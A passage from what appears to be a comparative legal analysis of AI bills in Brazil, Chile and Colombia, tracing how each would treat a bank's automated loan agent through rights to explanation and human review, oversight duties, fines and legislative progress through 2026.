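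| Explanation | Criteria and procedures | Nothing beyond the LGPD | Yes, within a reasonable time | Yes, within 15 days, extendable once |
| Contestation and review | Yes, if solely automated | Nothing beyond the LGPD | Yes | Yes, if the effects are significant |
| Human review | No | No | Yes, depending on context, risk and technology | Yes, unless proven impossible |

Article 5 gives people a right to know about their interactions with AI systems, including that an interaction is automated. An applicant who negotiates with the bank's agent by chat would learn that it is a machine. The wording helps less when an applicant fills in a web form, because the bank could argue that the applicant never interacted with the model that scored it. For high-risk systems, article 9 also requires AI actors to explain how people can exercise their rights. Whatever the level of risk, article 5 also protects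 people against unlawful discrimination and gives them a right to have discriminatory bias corrected.

Articles 6 and 7 would require a free explanation, in simple language, of a high-risk system's decision, recommendation or prediction. ANPD would set the deadlines, taking into account the system's complexity and the company's size. The explanation would have to be "sufficient, adequate and intelligible", but trade secrets would limit it and a later regulation would settle its content.

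The 2023 draft was more specific. It required companies to state which data they had processed, where the data came from, which criteria they had applied and, where appropriate, how they had weighted those criteria. They also had to state how much the system had contributed to the decision, so the loan applicant could have learned how small the clerk's role was.

**Contestation.** The person may challenge a high-risk system's result and ask for a review. Because this right extends to recommendations and predictions, the applicant could challenge the agent's recommendation directly, even though the clerk formally made the decision. The applicant would not have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

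**Human review.** Article 6 would restore the right to human review that President Bolsonaro's veto kept out of Brazil's data protection law (LGPD), but it makes that right depend on "context, risk and state of the art". A bank might argue that reviewing every small loan by hand is disproportionate to the sums involved. Under the 2023 draft, a company could refuse human review only if it proved that review was impossible, and it still had to re-examine the decision in light of the person's arguments. The Senate text requires "effective and proportionate" measures in every case but doesn't specify them.

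The draft also required a human to make the final determination when a decision was hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. The Senate text has no equivalent rule, only a provision that the people who oversee high-risk systems should prioritize irreversible effects.

People could enforce their rights before the competent authority or in court, individually or collectively. For disputes over small loans, collective action may be more realistic, since a consumer association could challenge a lending system on behalf of thousands of applicants and spread the cost of proving how it works.

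If lending is not high risk, the applicant gains much less. The bill does not amend article 20 of the LGPD and preserves rights under other laws, so the applicant would keep the existing right to review, with its limits. The bill would add only notice that the chat is automated and the rules against discrimination.

### Oversight of the bank's agent

Under article 8, human oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or reduce risks to people's rights, both in normal use and in misuse the company could reasonably foresee. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand and interpret it, make decisions about it and intervene.

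The bank's clerk, who spends a few seconds on each finished case, would struggle to meet this standard. The bank could rely on an exception for oversight that is demonstrably impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but it would then have to adopt effective alternatives, such as capping loan amounts or having a trained team study a sample of refusals in depth. Either would probably protect applicants better than the clerk's brief review.

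The governance measures in article 18 include documenting how much human oversight contributed to a system's results. An accurate record would show that the clerks spent seconds on each case and almost never disagreed with the agent. The bill does not entitle applicants to see the record, but a regulator could ask for it in an audit.

Article 25 of the bill would require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. The assessment must weigh risks and benefits to fundamental rights, describe the measures the company will take to address the risks, and consider whether those measures work. The company would have to complete it before putting the system on the market and update it at least when the system changes significantly. A company that must also write a data-protection impact report under the LGPD, Brazil's data-protection law, could combine the two. The conclusions would be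 public, except for trade secrets.

If a company discovers an unexpected and significant risk after release, it must immediately inform the sectoral authority and the other companies in the supply chain. Companies must also report serious security incidents, but that duty would begin only after the authority has set deadlines and criteria for severity.

Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also record who used a system and for what purpose, publish preliminary assessments, and give people easy access to a human explanation and human review of decisions that significantly affect them. This duty to provide human review doesn't have the qualifications about context and technology found in article 6. Someone refused a welfare benefit would therefore have a firmer right to human review than someone refused a job by a private employer.

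### Duties on general-purpose AI

A bank is more likely to build its agent on another company's model than to train its own. The bill would require the developer of a general-purpose or generative system to document the system's development and assess its expected risks, based on the uses the developer can reasonably foresee. Lending is probably a foreseeable use of a model that its developer sells to banks.

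The bill places heavier duties on systems with "systemic risk", which it defines as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition has no numerical threshold, so regulators would have considerable discretion. Before selling such a system, its developer must document tests and any risks it could not remove, use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data and write usable instructions. These duties apply even if the developer gives the model away under an open-source licence.

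Article 32 requires a developer that supplies a model through a programming interface to cooperate with the companies that build on the model for as long as it provides the service. The bank could use this duty to get information for its impact assessment or for an explanation to an applicant. But the developer only has to cooperate to the extent of its own participation, and it may not know how the bank combined the model with credit records and other software.

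### A regulator made of many regulators

The bill would set up a National System for the Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA) instead of a single AI agency. ANPD would coordinate the system and write general rules, for example on impact assessments and incident reports. Sectoral authorities would write specific rules for their own industries, and supervise and penalise the companies in them. ANPD would regulate activities that have no sectoral authority. A council for regulatory cooperation and a committee of experts would advise them.

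ANPD had lobbied for a leading role. In a preliminary analysis of the 2023 draft, it pointed to the bill's many overlaps with the LGPD and called itself a key authority for AI regulation because it protects privacy and personal data. Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, also supported ANPD as coordinator in a March 2026 technical note, but wanted changes to the risk categories.

Two authorities would oversee the bank's agent. The Central Bank, if it becomes the sectoral authority, would probably decide whether lending is high risk and whether the clerk's oversight is adequate. ANPD would still handle, under the LGPD, a complaint about the same loan refusal. Banking supervisors know lending better than a data-protection agency, but they are used to focusing on a bank's solvency and may pay less attention to an applicant's right to an explanation.

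The maximum fine would be 2% of a company's or group's Brazilian revenue, excluding taxes, up to R$50 million per violation, a limit that applies once revenue passes R$2.5 billion. For a bank with revenue of R$50 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.1% of revenue, which is unlikely to deter it. Regulators could also suspend a system or bar a company from processing certain databases. For a large lender, losing its loan software for several weeks could cost far more than the fine. A company that uses a prohibited system would face at least a fine and a full or partial suspension of its activities.

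Article 80 would delay most of the law until 730 days after publication. The bans and the rules on general-purpose AI would apply after 180 days, but the applicant would have to wait two years for the new rights. Even if the law were published in December 2026, those rights would not take effect until about December 2028.

### Why both sides objected

The committee's text went through seven versions, according to the legal-research service DataGuidance. Brasil de Fato reported in late 2024 that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the bill. Several late changes brought the text closer to what companies wanted.

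An earlier version of the bill listed the AI systems of internet platforms, such as social media, as high risk. Gomes removed them, calling the entry too generic and a possible threat to freedom of expression. According to his report, preliminary assessments also became voluntary, to respect and encourage economic freedom.

Gomes rejected amendments that would have limited the duties on general-purpose AI to high-risk systems, because the text already reserved those duties for systems with systemic risk. He also rejected a proposal to give business confederations three seats in the SIA, which he saw as a body for coordinating public authorities.

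Two senators also proposed guaranteeing human review whenever software disciplines or dismisses a worker. Gomes rejected this, saying that the text already contained minimum guarantees and that the executive branch should develop the debate further. Dismissal is on the high-risk list, so a worker could still request human review under article 6, but on the weaker terms described above.

On 3 December Gomes still defended a provision that let regulators classify a system as high risk because it threatened the integrity of information, free expression or the democratic process. The version the committee approved two days later omitted this criterion, and Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had dropped it at the opposition's request. A critic of the change told the newspaper that it diluted the text but might have little effect, because information integrity remained among the bill's founding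 principles. The critic seems to underestimate the effect, since a regulator cannot classify a system on a general principle alone.

Under the final text, only specific legislation may also regulate AI that moderates or recommends online content where this could affect free expression. Gomes had rejected the amendment containing this provision on 3 December, but the Senate's record lists it among those accepted on 5 December. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December, with four recorded votes against.

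Civil-society groups had also feared that senators would stop regulators from adding new high-risk uses. An article in Brasil de Fato warned that advanced safeguards would achieve little if they applied to only some companies. The groups largely prevailed on this point, because article 15 keeps regulators' power to add uses. They lost on the scope of people's rights, which matters more for a loan applicant, who must now depend on a regulator using its power to add uses.

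### Waiting in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. At a hearing on 16 September, the AI researcher Dora Kaufman asked deputies to rethink how supervisory functions are divided and to give Congress tools to demand accountability, according to slides published by the Chamber.

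Expectations for the bill differed widely in written submissions from this period. The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), studied the bill's effects on companies and called for clear rules that encourage innovation without sacrificing safety or fundamental rights. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) proposed new wording for the rights, risk categories and impact assessments, and the longest part of its submission was about the SIA.

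The SIA also has a constitutional problem. Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution reserves for the president the power to propose laws that create federal executive bodies, but a senator introduced Bill 2338. To try to avoid this problem, the Senate text authorises the executive to establish the system rather than creating it directly. A companion bill from the executive is meant to give the system a firmer legal basis. If Congress passed the main bill alone, companies could challenge the regulator's powers when it tried to use them.

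Ribeiro still had not finished his report in June 2026. Early that month, the deputy argued for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). The phrase suggests a law that can adapt as the technology changes, which would fit the Senate's open list of high-risk uses.

Days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still drafting, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first, Lins reported on 9 June in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). This was sensible, because the Senate would have the last word on any amendments the Chamber made.

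In July the vote on the bill was delayed until after the October elections. Startupi pointed out that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law but would have to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict rules. Ribeiro continued to promote the bill during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, and Senado Notícias also mentioned a separate bill on AI governance in the public sector.

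The Chamber returned to technology policy after the elections, but with a different bill. In early December it passed rules to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). The bill, which now goes to the Senate, does not regulate automated decisions about loan applicants.

A smaller bill might help those applicants sooner. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text on the rights of AI consumers. It includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If its right to human review applies at every level of risk, a refused borrower would no longer need to show that lending is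 high risk. The bill would still have to pass both chambers.

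## What would Chile's AI bill require, and what would the government's new text change?

Chile's AI bill has gone through three main versions. President Gabriel Boric's government filed the first in May 2024, the Chamber of Deputies passed a shorter one, and President José Antonio Kast's government filed a replacement on 4 December 2026. None would require the bank to ask for permission before using its loan agent. The first two would give the bank extra duties if lending counts as high risk, while the third would leave penalties to other laws.

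### What the 2024 bill covers and bans

Deputies began discussing their own AI bill (Bulletin 15.869-19) in April 2023 and later merged it with Bulletin 16.821-19, which Boric's government had filed. The text from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia applies to developers that supply AI systems in Chile and to deployers based there. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems' output is used in Chile, so a firm abroad that rented the agent to the bank would have duties too. The bill exempts national defence, research before release and most open-source components.

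Article 6 bans seven kinds of system. Two involve manipulation. The others are:

- sorting people by sensitive biometric data in a way that harms or discriminates against them
- "generic" social scoring
- live biometric identification in public places, except by police and prosecutors
- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images
- inferring emotions at work, in schools, at borders or in criminal justice

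The ban on social scoring could affect the bank because, unlike Brazil's, it applies to private companies. It covers systems that rate people by their social behaviour, socioeconomic level or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. A credit score arguably rates people by socioeconomic level, and a refusal is detrimental to the applicant. The bank would answer that its score serves one purpose and so isn't "generic", as the ban requires. That reading is more sensible because the explanatory message describes the problem as unfair or discriminatory treatment. Still, the wording is loose for a ban that carries the bill's highest fine.

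### Who would put lending on the list

The 2024 text leaves the list of high-risk systems to the science ministry. Even if lending met the general test in article 7, the bank could argue that it had no high-risk duties until the ministry listed its kind of system.

The advisory council would update its proposed list at least every two years. The science minister would chair the council, which would also have eight government representatives. The minister would choose the other seven members, who would be three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. This would give the ministry considerable control over a question that article 7 leaves vague, and a later government could keep the list short without amending the law.

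### What the bank would have to do

If lending were on the list, article 8 would impose seven sets of rules. The table applies them to the bank's agent.

| Rule | What it would mean for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Assess risks throughout the agent's life and plan for failures |
| Data governance | Manage training data in a way that suits lending, as far as technically possible |
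| Technical documentation | Keep intelligible documents showing that the agent meets the rules |
| Records | Build in the ability to log information and security events while the agent runs |
| Transparency | Make the agent reasonably understandable to the bank and to applicants |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that technically trained people can supervise it |
| Accuracy and security | Keep the agent accurate, reliable and secure |

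Regulators could set different standards for smaller companies.

The oversight rule covers how companies design and develop a system, and does not expressly require the bank to supervise it. An agent with a stop button and a screen for a trained reviewer might therefore comply even if the clerk approved each case in five seconds. Article 4 adds a general principle that companies must develop and use AI so that humans can adequately control it, but article 24, which lists the punishable breaches, does not mention the principles.

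The list of punishable breaches also omits articles 9 and 10. Article 9 would require the bank to switch off, withdraw or recall an agent that broke the rules. Article 10 would require it to monitor the agent after release and collect data on its performance, which might reveal that clerks almost never reject its recommendations. The data-protection agency could investigate a breach of either article, but it could fine the bank only if the bank had also broken a ban, a rule in article 8 or the duty to disclose that customers are dealing with a machine.

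The 2024 bill also gives the applicant no right to human review. Under one of its principles, companies should explain, where appropriate, how a system reached its results. An applicant who suffered harm could complain to the agency, which would have to resolve the complaint. The applicant would have to rely on Law 21.719, once it takes effect, for a right to an explanation and a review.

### Incidents and fines

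The bill defines a serious incident to include death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and damage to people, property or the environment. Near misses also count. If the bank's agent sent a customer's money to the wrong account, that would probably qualify, and a faulty transfer that an employee stopped in time might too.

Anyone who identifies a serious incident *may* report it to the data-protection agency. The agency then informs the company, which must notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident. The article does not expressly require a company to report an incident it discovers itself. This is a serious weakness, because often only the bank will know that its agent malfunctioned. Brazil's bill would make companies report serious security incidents.

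The bill sets fines in *unidades tributarias mensuales* (UTM), a Chilean unit of account that rises with inflation. Using the values that Diario Financiero displayed in early December 2026 beside the article by Olmos and Rivera, the maximum fines are:

- 5,000 UTM, or about US$354,000, for failing to disclose that people are dealing with a machine
- 10,000 UTM, or about US$708,000, for breaking the rules on high-risk systems
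- 20,000 UTM, or about US$1.42 million, for using a banned system

Brazil's maximum fine of R$50 million is about US$8.8 million at the same exchange rates, roughly six times Chile's. The Chilean agency would consider a company's size and sales when setting a fine, but could not exceed the bill's limits. A large bank might rather pay even the highest fine than give up a profitable lending system.

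Companies could also test new systems in a *sandbox*, a controlled trial that a public body supervises under an agreed plan. A company that followed the plan in good faith would not face fines, though it would still have to compensate anyone it harmed.

### What the Chamber changed

The Chamber approved the merged bill and sent it to the Senate, according to CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*. Before the vote, deputies heard from more than 35 organisations and experts, and the government proposed amendments five times, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), an analysis published by the Catholic University's public policy centre. By the time the Chamber approved it, the bill had gone from just over 30 permanent articles to 18 and no longer included the advisory council.

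The Chamber kept the four tiers but defined high risk only as a significant risk to fundamental rights, removing the references to health, safety, the environment and consumers' rights. Chile's Constitution already protects physical integrity and a clean environment, so the change probably matters most for consumers. A refused borrower would have to show that the agent poses a risk to a fundamental right, such as equality before the law or the protection of personal data, and not just to consumers' rights.

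The new text also consistently classifies *uses* of AI instead of switching between uses and systems. If "use" meant a purpose such as lending, the bank's agent could be high risk when it decides on a loan and limited risk when it chats. But the Chamber defined "use" mostly as stages in a product's life: developing, testing, validating, distributing or selling a system, or putting it into service. The definition also includes any other activity by a company the bill covers, and the bank would have to rely on the words "any activity" to treat the loan decision and the chat as separate uses.

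The new text narrows the definition of an incident to uses that actually cause harm, so the transfer that an employee stopped in time would no longer count. It also adds copyright infringement to the definition.

### Objections from the Supreme Court and the Catholic University

The Supreme Court commented on the 2024 bill because Congress must consult it on laws that affect the courts' powers. Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024) contains no objection to the risk tiers. The judges looked mainly at how a company could challenge a decision by the data-protection agency. The bill would send these cases to the court of appeal where the claimant is based. The judges preferred to let claimants choose among courts in other places, including where the agency made its decision or where the decision had its effects. They also wanted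 claimants to be able to correct defective claims, and asked legislators to specify what kind of appeal the Supreme Court would hear.

Chile already has around 100 different procedures for disputes with public bodies, and the judges wanted more uniform rules. They supported a faster procedure for people who sue over harm from AI.

The Catholic University's criticism goes much further. Amunátegui and colleagues proposed abandoning both the general law and the tiers. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that a framework law for it makes as little sense as one for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot raises consumer-law questions when it answers customers and medical-liability questions when it assists in surgery. Banks, hospitals and transport companies already have specialist regulators, so in the critics' view another set of rules would add costs and make it less clear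 who is responsible for what.

They also doubted that anyone could enforce the tiers. Companies without the resources to comply might not declare that they use AI, and the bill gave the data-protection agency new work without a clear increase in its budget. The agency's absence in 2026 has strengthened this objection.

Instead, Amunátegui and colleagues wanted specialist regulators to write rules for their own industries, and common technical standards to govern how companies build and train AI models. If a company was certified as compliant, the law would presume it had taken due care, and courts would deal with any harm. Public bodies would need an audit before using AI to allocate benefits, and the people affected could ask for reasons they could understand.

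This approach would work better for large, provable losses than for a refused loan. Amunátegui and colleagues themselves observe that digital technology often causes small losses to many people, who usually have no standing to sue and whose individual claims are worth almost nothing. A refused loan applicant is in much the same position. Courts are unlikely to correct a lending system if hardly anyone can afford to bring a case. The duties in article 8 have the advantage of not depending on a lawsuit. The proposal for public bodies is more convincing, partly because it would require checks before a decision affects anyone.

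In 2025 the science ministry, then still under Boric, replied to the complaint that the bill would hold up innovation. It said the bill required no prior authorisation, only compliance with requirements for certain uses, which the authorities would check afterwards. The ministry was right that the bank would not need official approval for its agent. But several of the rules in article 8 concern design and documentation, so the bank would have to do much of the compliance work before launch. The ministry's reply therefore does not answer the critics' complaint about cost.

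### The Kast government's change of course

Science Minister Ximena Lincolao publicly rejected the inherited bill in August 2026. She called it "incongruous" and objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government looked to the United States and Singapore instead. Experts in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) warned that the challenge would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

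In October, Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma and said the government wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, Cooperativa reported. The 2024 bill already enabled some of this through its sandboxes and its exemption for research before release. But the exemption did not cover tests in real conditions, so the bank would still have had duties if it tested a high-risk loan agent on actual applicants.

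According to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (4 November 2026), the president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that had filed the 2024 bill also objected to Lincolao's draft on technical, legal and fiscal grounds. One proposal, which critics in the government opposed because of its cost to public finances, would have given technology companies 100% accelerated depreciation. This generally lets a company deduct the whole cost of an asset from its taxable profit at once instead of over several years.

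The Senate committee voted for the existing bill in early November, before the government had settled these disagreements. According to CNN Chile, the Senate described the aim as a rule proportionate to the context and actual impact of each technology. Supporters of either approach could accept this aim, because risk tiers and separate rules for each industry are both ways to make duties proportionate.

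The government filed its substitute amendment a month later. The proposed framework law leaves penalties to other laws and, according to Olmos and Rivera, focuses heavily on the state. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works will be left for debate, which suggests the finance ministry at least postponed the tax benefit.

The amendment has much in common with the Catholic University's proposals, especially its reliance on sectoral penalties and its attention to public bodies. But the government still chose a framework law, which Amunátegui and colleagues had called a mistake.

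### What would change for the bank

The table compares the three versions from the bank's point of view.

| Question | 2024 bill | Text the Chamber passed | Government's text, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bank need prior authorisation? | No | No | No |
| When would lending bring extra duties? | When the science ministry lists it as high risk | When it poses a significant risk to fundamental rights | No risk tiers, according to the minister's October plan |
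| Where do the penalties come from? | The bill itself, up to 10,000 UTM for breaking high-risk rules | The bill itself | Sectoral and general laws |

Dropping prior authorisation would change little for the bank, because the earlier versions did not require it either. Removing the tiers would matter much more, because the rules in article 8 apply only to high-risk systems. Without that category, the bank would not have to assess risks, keep logs or make human oversight possible, unless the government's text imposes these duties in another way. In their summary, Olmos and Rivera do not say whether it does, or whether it contains any rule on automated decisions. Because the text focuses on the state, such duties might apply only to public bodies. A welfare office would then face stricter rules than a bank using the same software.

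Leaving penalties to other laws works only if those laws impose a duty on the bank. Consumer law and Law 21.719 both do, and neither depends on the AI bill. But their duties mostly help applicants after a refusal, whereas article 8 was meant to make companies find faults before and during use.

Chile's financial regulator, the Comisión para el Mercado Financiero, could fill part of this gap with its own rules. By December 2025 it had consulted the public on technical rules for AI in investment advice and algorithmic trading, according to Amunátegui and colleagues. Lending raises different problems, such as discrimination against applicants, and would probably need separate rules.

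The government's text is still a proposal. The Constitution requires amendments to relate directly to a bill's core ideas, and opponents could argue that a text without risk tiers is a different bill. The government could respond that article 1 of the Chamber's text lists promoting AI among the law's aims. If the Senate adopts the replacement, the Chamber must vote on the changes. If deputies reject them, a joint committee of both houses will try to agree on a text.

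## What do Colombia and Mexico propose, and what has Peru enacted?

Colombia's last government drafted an AI bill with risk tiers much like those in Chile's 2024 text, but Congress let it lapse in June 2026 without debating it. Mexico has no general AI law, partly because its Constitution does not clearly allow Congress to pass one. Peru has a statute and a detailed regulation, though neither sets fines.

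### Colombia's four tiers

Three ministers and a group of legislators filed Bill 43 in Colombia's Senate on 28 July 2025. It was the government's second attempt. An earlier version, Bill 442 from May 2025, got as far as the rapporteur's report that comes before a committee's first debate (*Informe de ponencia para primer debate*).

Bill 43 reached the same point in December. Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025) prints the bill as filed beside the changes its rapporteurs wanted. Article 5 has four tiers:

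- **Critical risk.** Companies and public bodies may not put these systems to general use. Examples include some manipulative systems, social scoring by public authorities and live biometric identification by authorities in public places without a court's authorisation.
- **High risk.** These systems need risk management, human oversight and an assessment of whether they meet the rules, all before release.
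- **Transparency obligations.** Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Realistic fake images, audio and video must carry a label.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

The top tier's ban would have exceptions. Scientists could study critical-risk systems, and developers could run pilots with "high public value", if they had independent ethical supervision, strict controls and a legitimate purpose defined in advance. As in Brazil, this tier would not cover a private bank's scoring of its customers' social behaviour.

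Colombia's bill names eight areas from which the national AI authority would draw up a list of high-risk uses: product safety, critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement, justice and democratic processes, and remote biometric identification. According to the rapporteurs' report, the bill's risk tiers are modeled on the EU's AI Act. The bill omits credit scoring, which the EU Act lists under the same heading as public benefits.

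The authority could still add lending to the eight initial areas if it consulted the public and gave reasons. Article 5 requires it to give known and demonstrable risks priority over speculative ones. That would probably help a refused borrower, since a regulator can measure discrimination in lending by comparing refusals across groups. It might make rules harder to justify for newer products such as the bank's agent, because there has been little time to record their failures.

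### What the bank would have owed its applicants

If lending stayed off the list, the bank would only have had to follow general principles and tell applicants that the agent was a machine.

If the authority listed lending, article 6 would require the bank to assess the agent's impact before using it and after any substantial change. The assessment would have to cover discrimination, data quality and representativeness, the agent's accuracy, and human oversight. The bank would review it at least once a year. This duty falls on deployers, so the bank would depend on the developer for information about the training data.

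The bill's definition of human oversight is stricter than Chile's. It requires "significant" intervention by people who can supervise, modify, stop or reverse automated decisions when necessary, so the clerk's five-second approval would probably not qualify.

However, the general principle that applies to every AI system is weaker than the definition. Article 3 requires systems to operate in a way that *permits* adequate human control, audit and supervision. As under Chile's 2024 bill, a stop button might be enough even if nobody used it. The stricter reading would matter mainly for high-risk systems, where article 5 makes oversight a condition of release.

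The bill's chapters on risk and governance do not give people who are refused a loan the right to demand human review from a private company. The bill defines explainability as a system's ability to present its decisions intelgibly to the people affected, but does not let an applicant bring a claim against the bank on that basis. Article 10 is stricter with public bodies, whose AI-assisted decisions must be clear enough for citizens to question and must allow review when necessary. Officials also remain answerable for how they use the software.

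### A science ministry as regulator

Colombia's science ministry presented the bill as an adaptive approach that promotes innovation (MinCiencias, 2025). The ministry would have led the new national AI authority. Article 7 would have let it issue binding opinions on a system's level of risk and binding recommendations on how to correct it. The authorities that already supervise each industry would have decided whether to suspend or restrict a system.

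In the bank's case, the ministry could therefore classify the loan agent as high risk, and the banking supervisor would decide whether to stop it. The consumer and data-protection regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, would keep its own powers. According to the rapporteurs' summary, penalties could include fines and, for serious breaches, the temporary suspension or closure of an AI system, but authorities were to prefer teaching and correction to punishment.

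The same ministry would promote AI research and decide which products should face stricter rules, two roles that are in tension. Article 7 also directs it to avoid disproportionate restrictions. Brazil's bill gives the coordinating role to a data-protection agency, which has less reason to worry about holding back the industry whose products it classifies.

The rapporteurs also amended the bill so that developers "must", rather than "may", test high-risk systems in a regulatory sandbox. This amendment could have mattered more to companies than any of the above. Read literally, it would have barred the bank from launching a high-risk agent without first testing the agent under a plan that officials had approved. That is close to prior authorisation, which Chile's bill avoided.

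The amendment may have been a drafting slip. The rest of the sentence sets conditions for a trial, which fits "may" better than "must", and the comment beside the change gives no policy reason for it. No committee voted on the amendment.

### An urgent bill that nobody debated

A request for urgent treatment of Bill 43 went to Congress on 8 September 2025. Under article 163 of the Constitution, an urgency message from the president gives each chamber 30 days to decide on a bill, and the committees of both chambers can debate it together. The Chamber did not name its rapporteur until 18 November. Outside experts were still sending the committees comments in March 2026, including the *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026) from the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a group of universities and other organisations.

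The technology industry's association asked Congress to shelve the bill, arguing that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. The bill lapsed more than nine months later, on 19 June 2026, without a debate or a vote (Lozano, 2026, *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*).

These figures are weak evidence of the bill's immediate cost. A company that does not use AI would have had no duties, and article 6 exempts every system below high risk from the impact assessment. The association has a better point if it means that small companies might put off adopting AI because they can't tell which tier they would be in. That uncertainty could have lasted a while, because the bill gave the government up to 24 months after enactment to settle the technical details of the tiers.

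Colombia's legislative year ends on 20 June. Shortly before the deadline, El Universal's *Los proyectos de ley que el Senado debe aprobar* (2026) warned that bills still waiting in the Senate would lose their progress. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2026) explains that an ordinary bill carries over to the next legislative year if it has passed at least its first debate in one chamber, so Bill 43 could have carried over with a single committee vote.

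### Why stronger rights would face a harder deadline

The carry-over rule does not apply to bills for *statutory laws* (*leyes estatutarias*), which rank above ordinary statutes. Under Article 152 of Colombia's Constitution, Congress must use a statutory law to regulate fundamental rights and the procedures for protecting them. Article 153 makes these laws hard to pass. Congress must complete all debates on the bill within one legislative year and approve it by an absolute majority of the members of each chamber, and the Constitutional Court must review it before the president signs it.

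The Court generally requires this procedure only for laws that regulate a fundamental right directly and comprehensively, or that define its core. If every law that touched a fundamental right needed it, Congress could pass very little by ordinary means. Colombia passed its 2012 data-protection law and its 2008 financial-data law as statutory laws because control over one's personal data is a fundamental right there.

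If legislators choose the easier route, the Court could strike down the law. In 2011, it struck down the rules on the right of petition in a new administrative code because Congress had put them in an ordinary law. It left the rules in force until the end of 2014 so that Congress could replace them.

A general right to contest automated decisions would face the same objection, because it would add to people's control over their data and probably to due process. An AI bill is safer as an ordinary law if it places duties on companies and leaves individual claims to other laws. This may be one reason Bill 43 gives the refused borrower so little, although its drafters don't say so.

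The statutory route has not worked for AI either. Members of the Chamber filed AI bills as statutory laws in 2023 and 2024, and neither completed the process within its legislative year. Even a bill with broad support can miss this deadline, because two committees and both full chambers must vote on it between July and the following June, while also handling the budget.

Colombia's legislators can therefore write a modest ordinary law, which may carry over from one year to the next, or a law with strong individual rights, which has to pass every vote within eleven months. They could also keep the tiers in an ordinary law and use the statutory procedure to add a short article on automated decisions to the data-protection law. A short text would have a better chance of passing on time.

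### The bills in the new Congress

Sergio Michelsen, a partner at the law firm Brigard Urrutia, told Semana that Congress had archived Bill 43 rather than suspended it, so any AI law would need a new text and a full set of debates (*Más controles o más innovación*, 2026).

The Congress that took office in July 2026 received several such texts within weeks. The table shows the stages that Universidad Externado de Colombia recorded up to 6 August.

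| Bill | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 2026, Chamber | Ethical and responsible development of AI | Awaiting rapporteurs for the first debate |
| 65 of 2026, Senate | Comprehensive regulation of AI, with human oversight among its principles | Not yet sent to committee |
| 125 of 2026, Senate | AI and the right to work | Not yet sent to committee |
| 138 of 2026, Senate | Promotion and responsible use of AI, with technological neutrality among its principles | Not yet sent to committee |

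Bill 25 is the closest successor to the government's bill. Adolfo Gómez of the law firm Garrigues told Semana that it largely repeats the earlier articles, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. If so, the refused borrower would be in much the same position as before, because credit would still be missing from the list, though the science ministry could add it.

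Senator John Amaya's Bill 65, a rival proposal for a general AI law, aims to regulate AI "integrally" (Gaceta del Congreso, *Proyecto de Ley número 65 de 2026 Senado*, 2026). A separate bill on public services would use AI to simplify dealings with the state and is meant to avoid opaque decisions made without controls (Gaceta del Congreso, *Proyecto de Ley número 102 de 2026 Cámara*, 2026).

By early October, Lozano had counted two new AI initiatives and complained that neither starts from a serious study of who would lose their job. The complaint is fair for the general bills, which deal mainly with risk and discrimination, but Lozano overlooks Bill 125, whose stated purpose is to protect job stability.

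The new government of President Abelardo de la Espriella has less reason to support Bill 25 than the previous government had to support the original bill. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a partner at the law firm Serrano Martínez, expects the new government not to back the bill as it stands because it could harm the industry. Legislators from several parties have formed a joint commission on digital policy, which wants rules proportionate to risk but doesn't want to copy foreign models automatically. That position is compatible with risk tiers, though perhaps not with tiers taken so closely from the EU.

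To survive beyond June 2027, Bill 25 needs at least one committee to approve it by then.

### A judge asks ChatGPT

Colombia's Congress has failed to legislate on AI, but the Constitutional Court has set rules for judges who use it. Its ruling T-323 of August 2024 reviewed a January 2023 judgment by Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, in a case about an autistic child's health-care fees. Padilla upheld a lower court's order in the child's favour and included ChatGPT's answers in the judgment.

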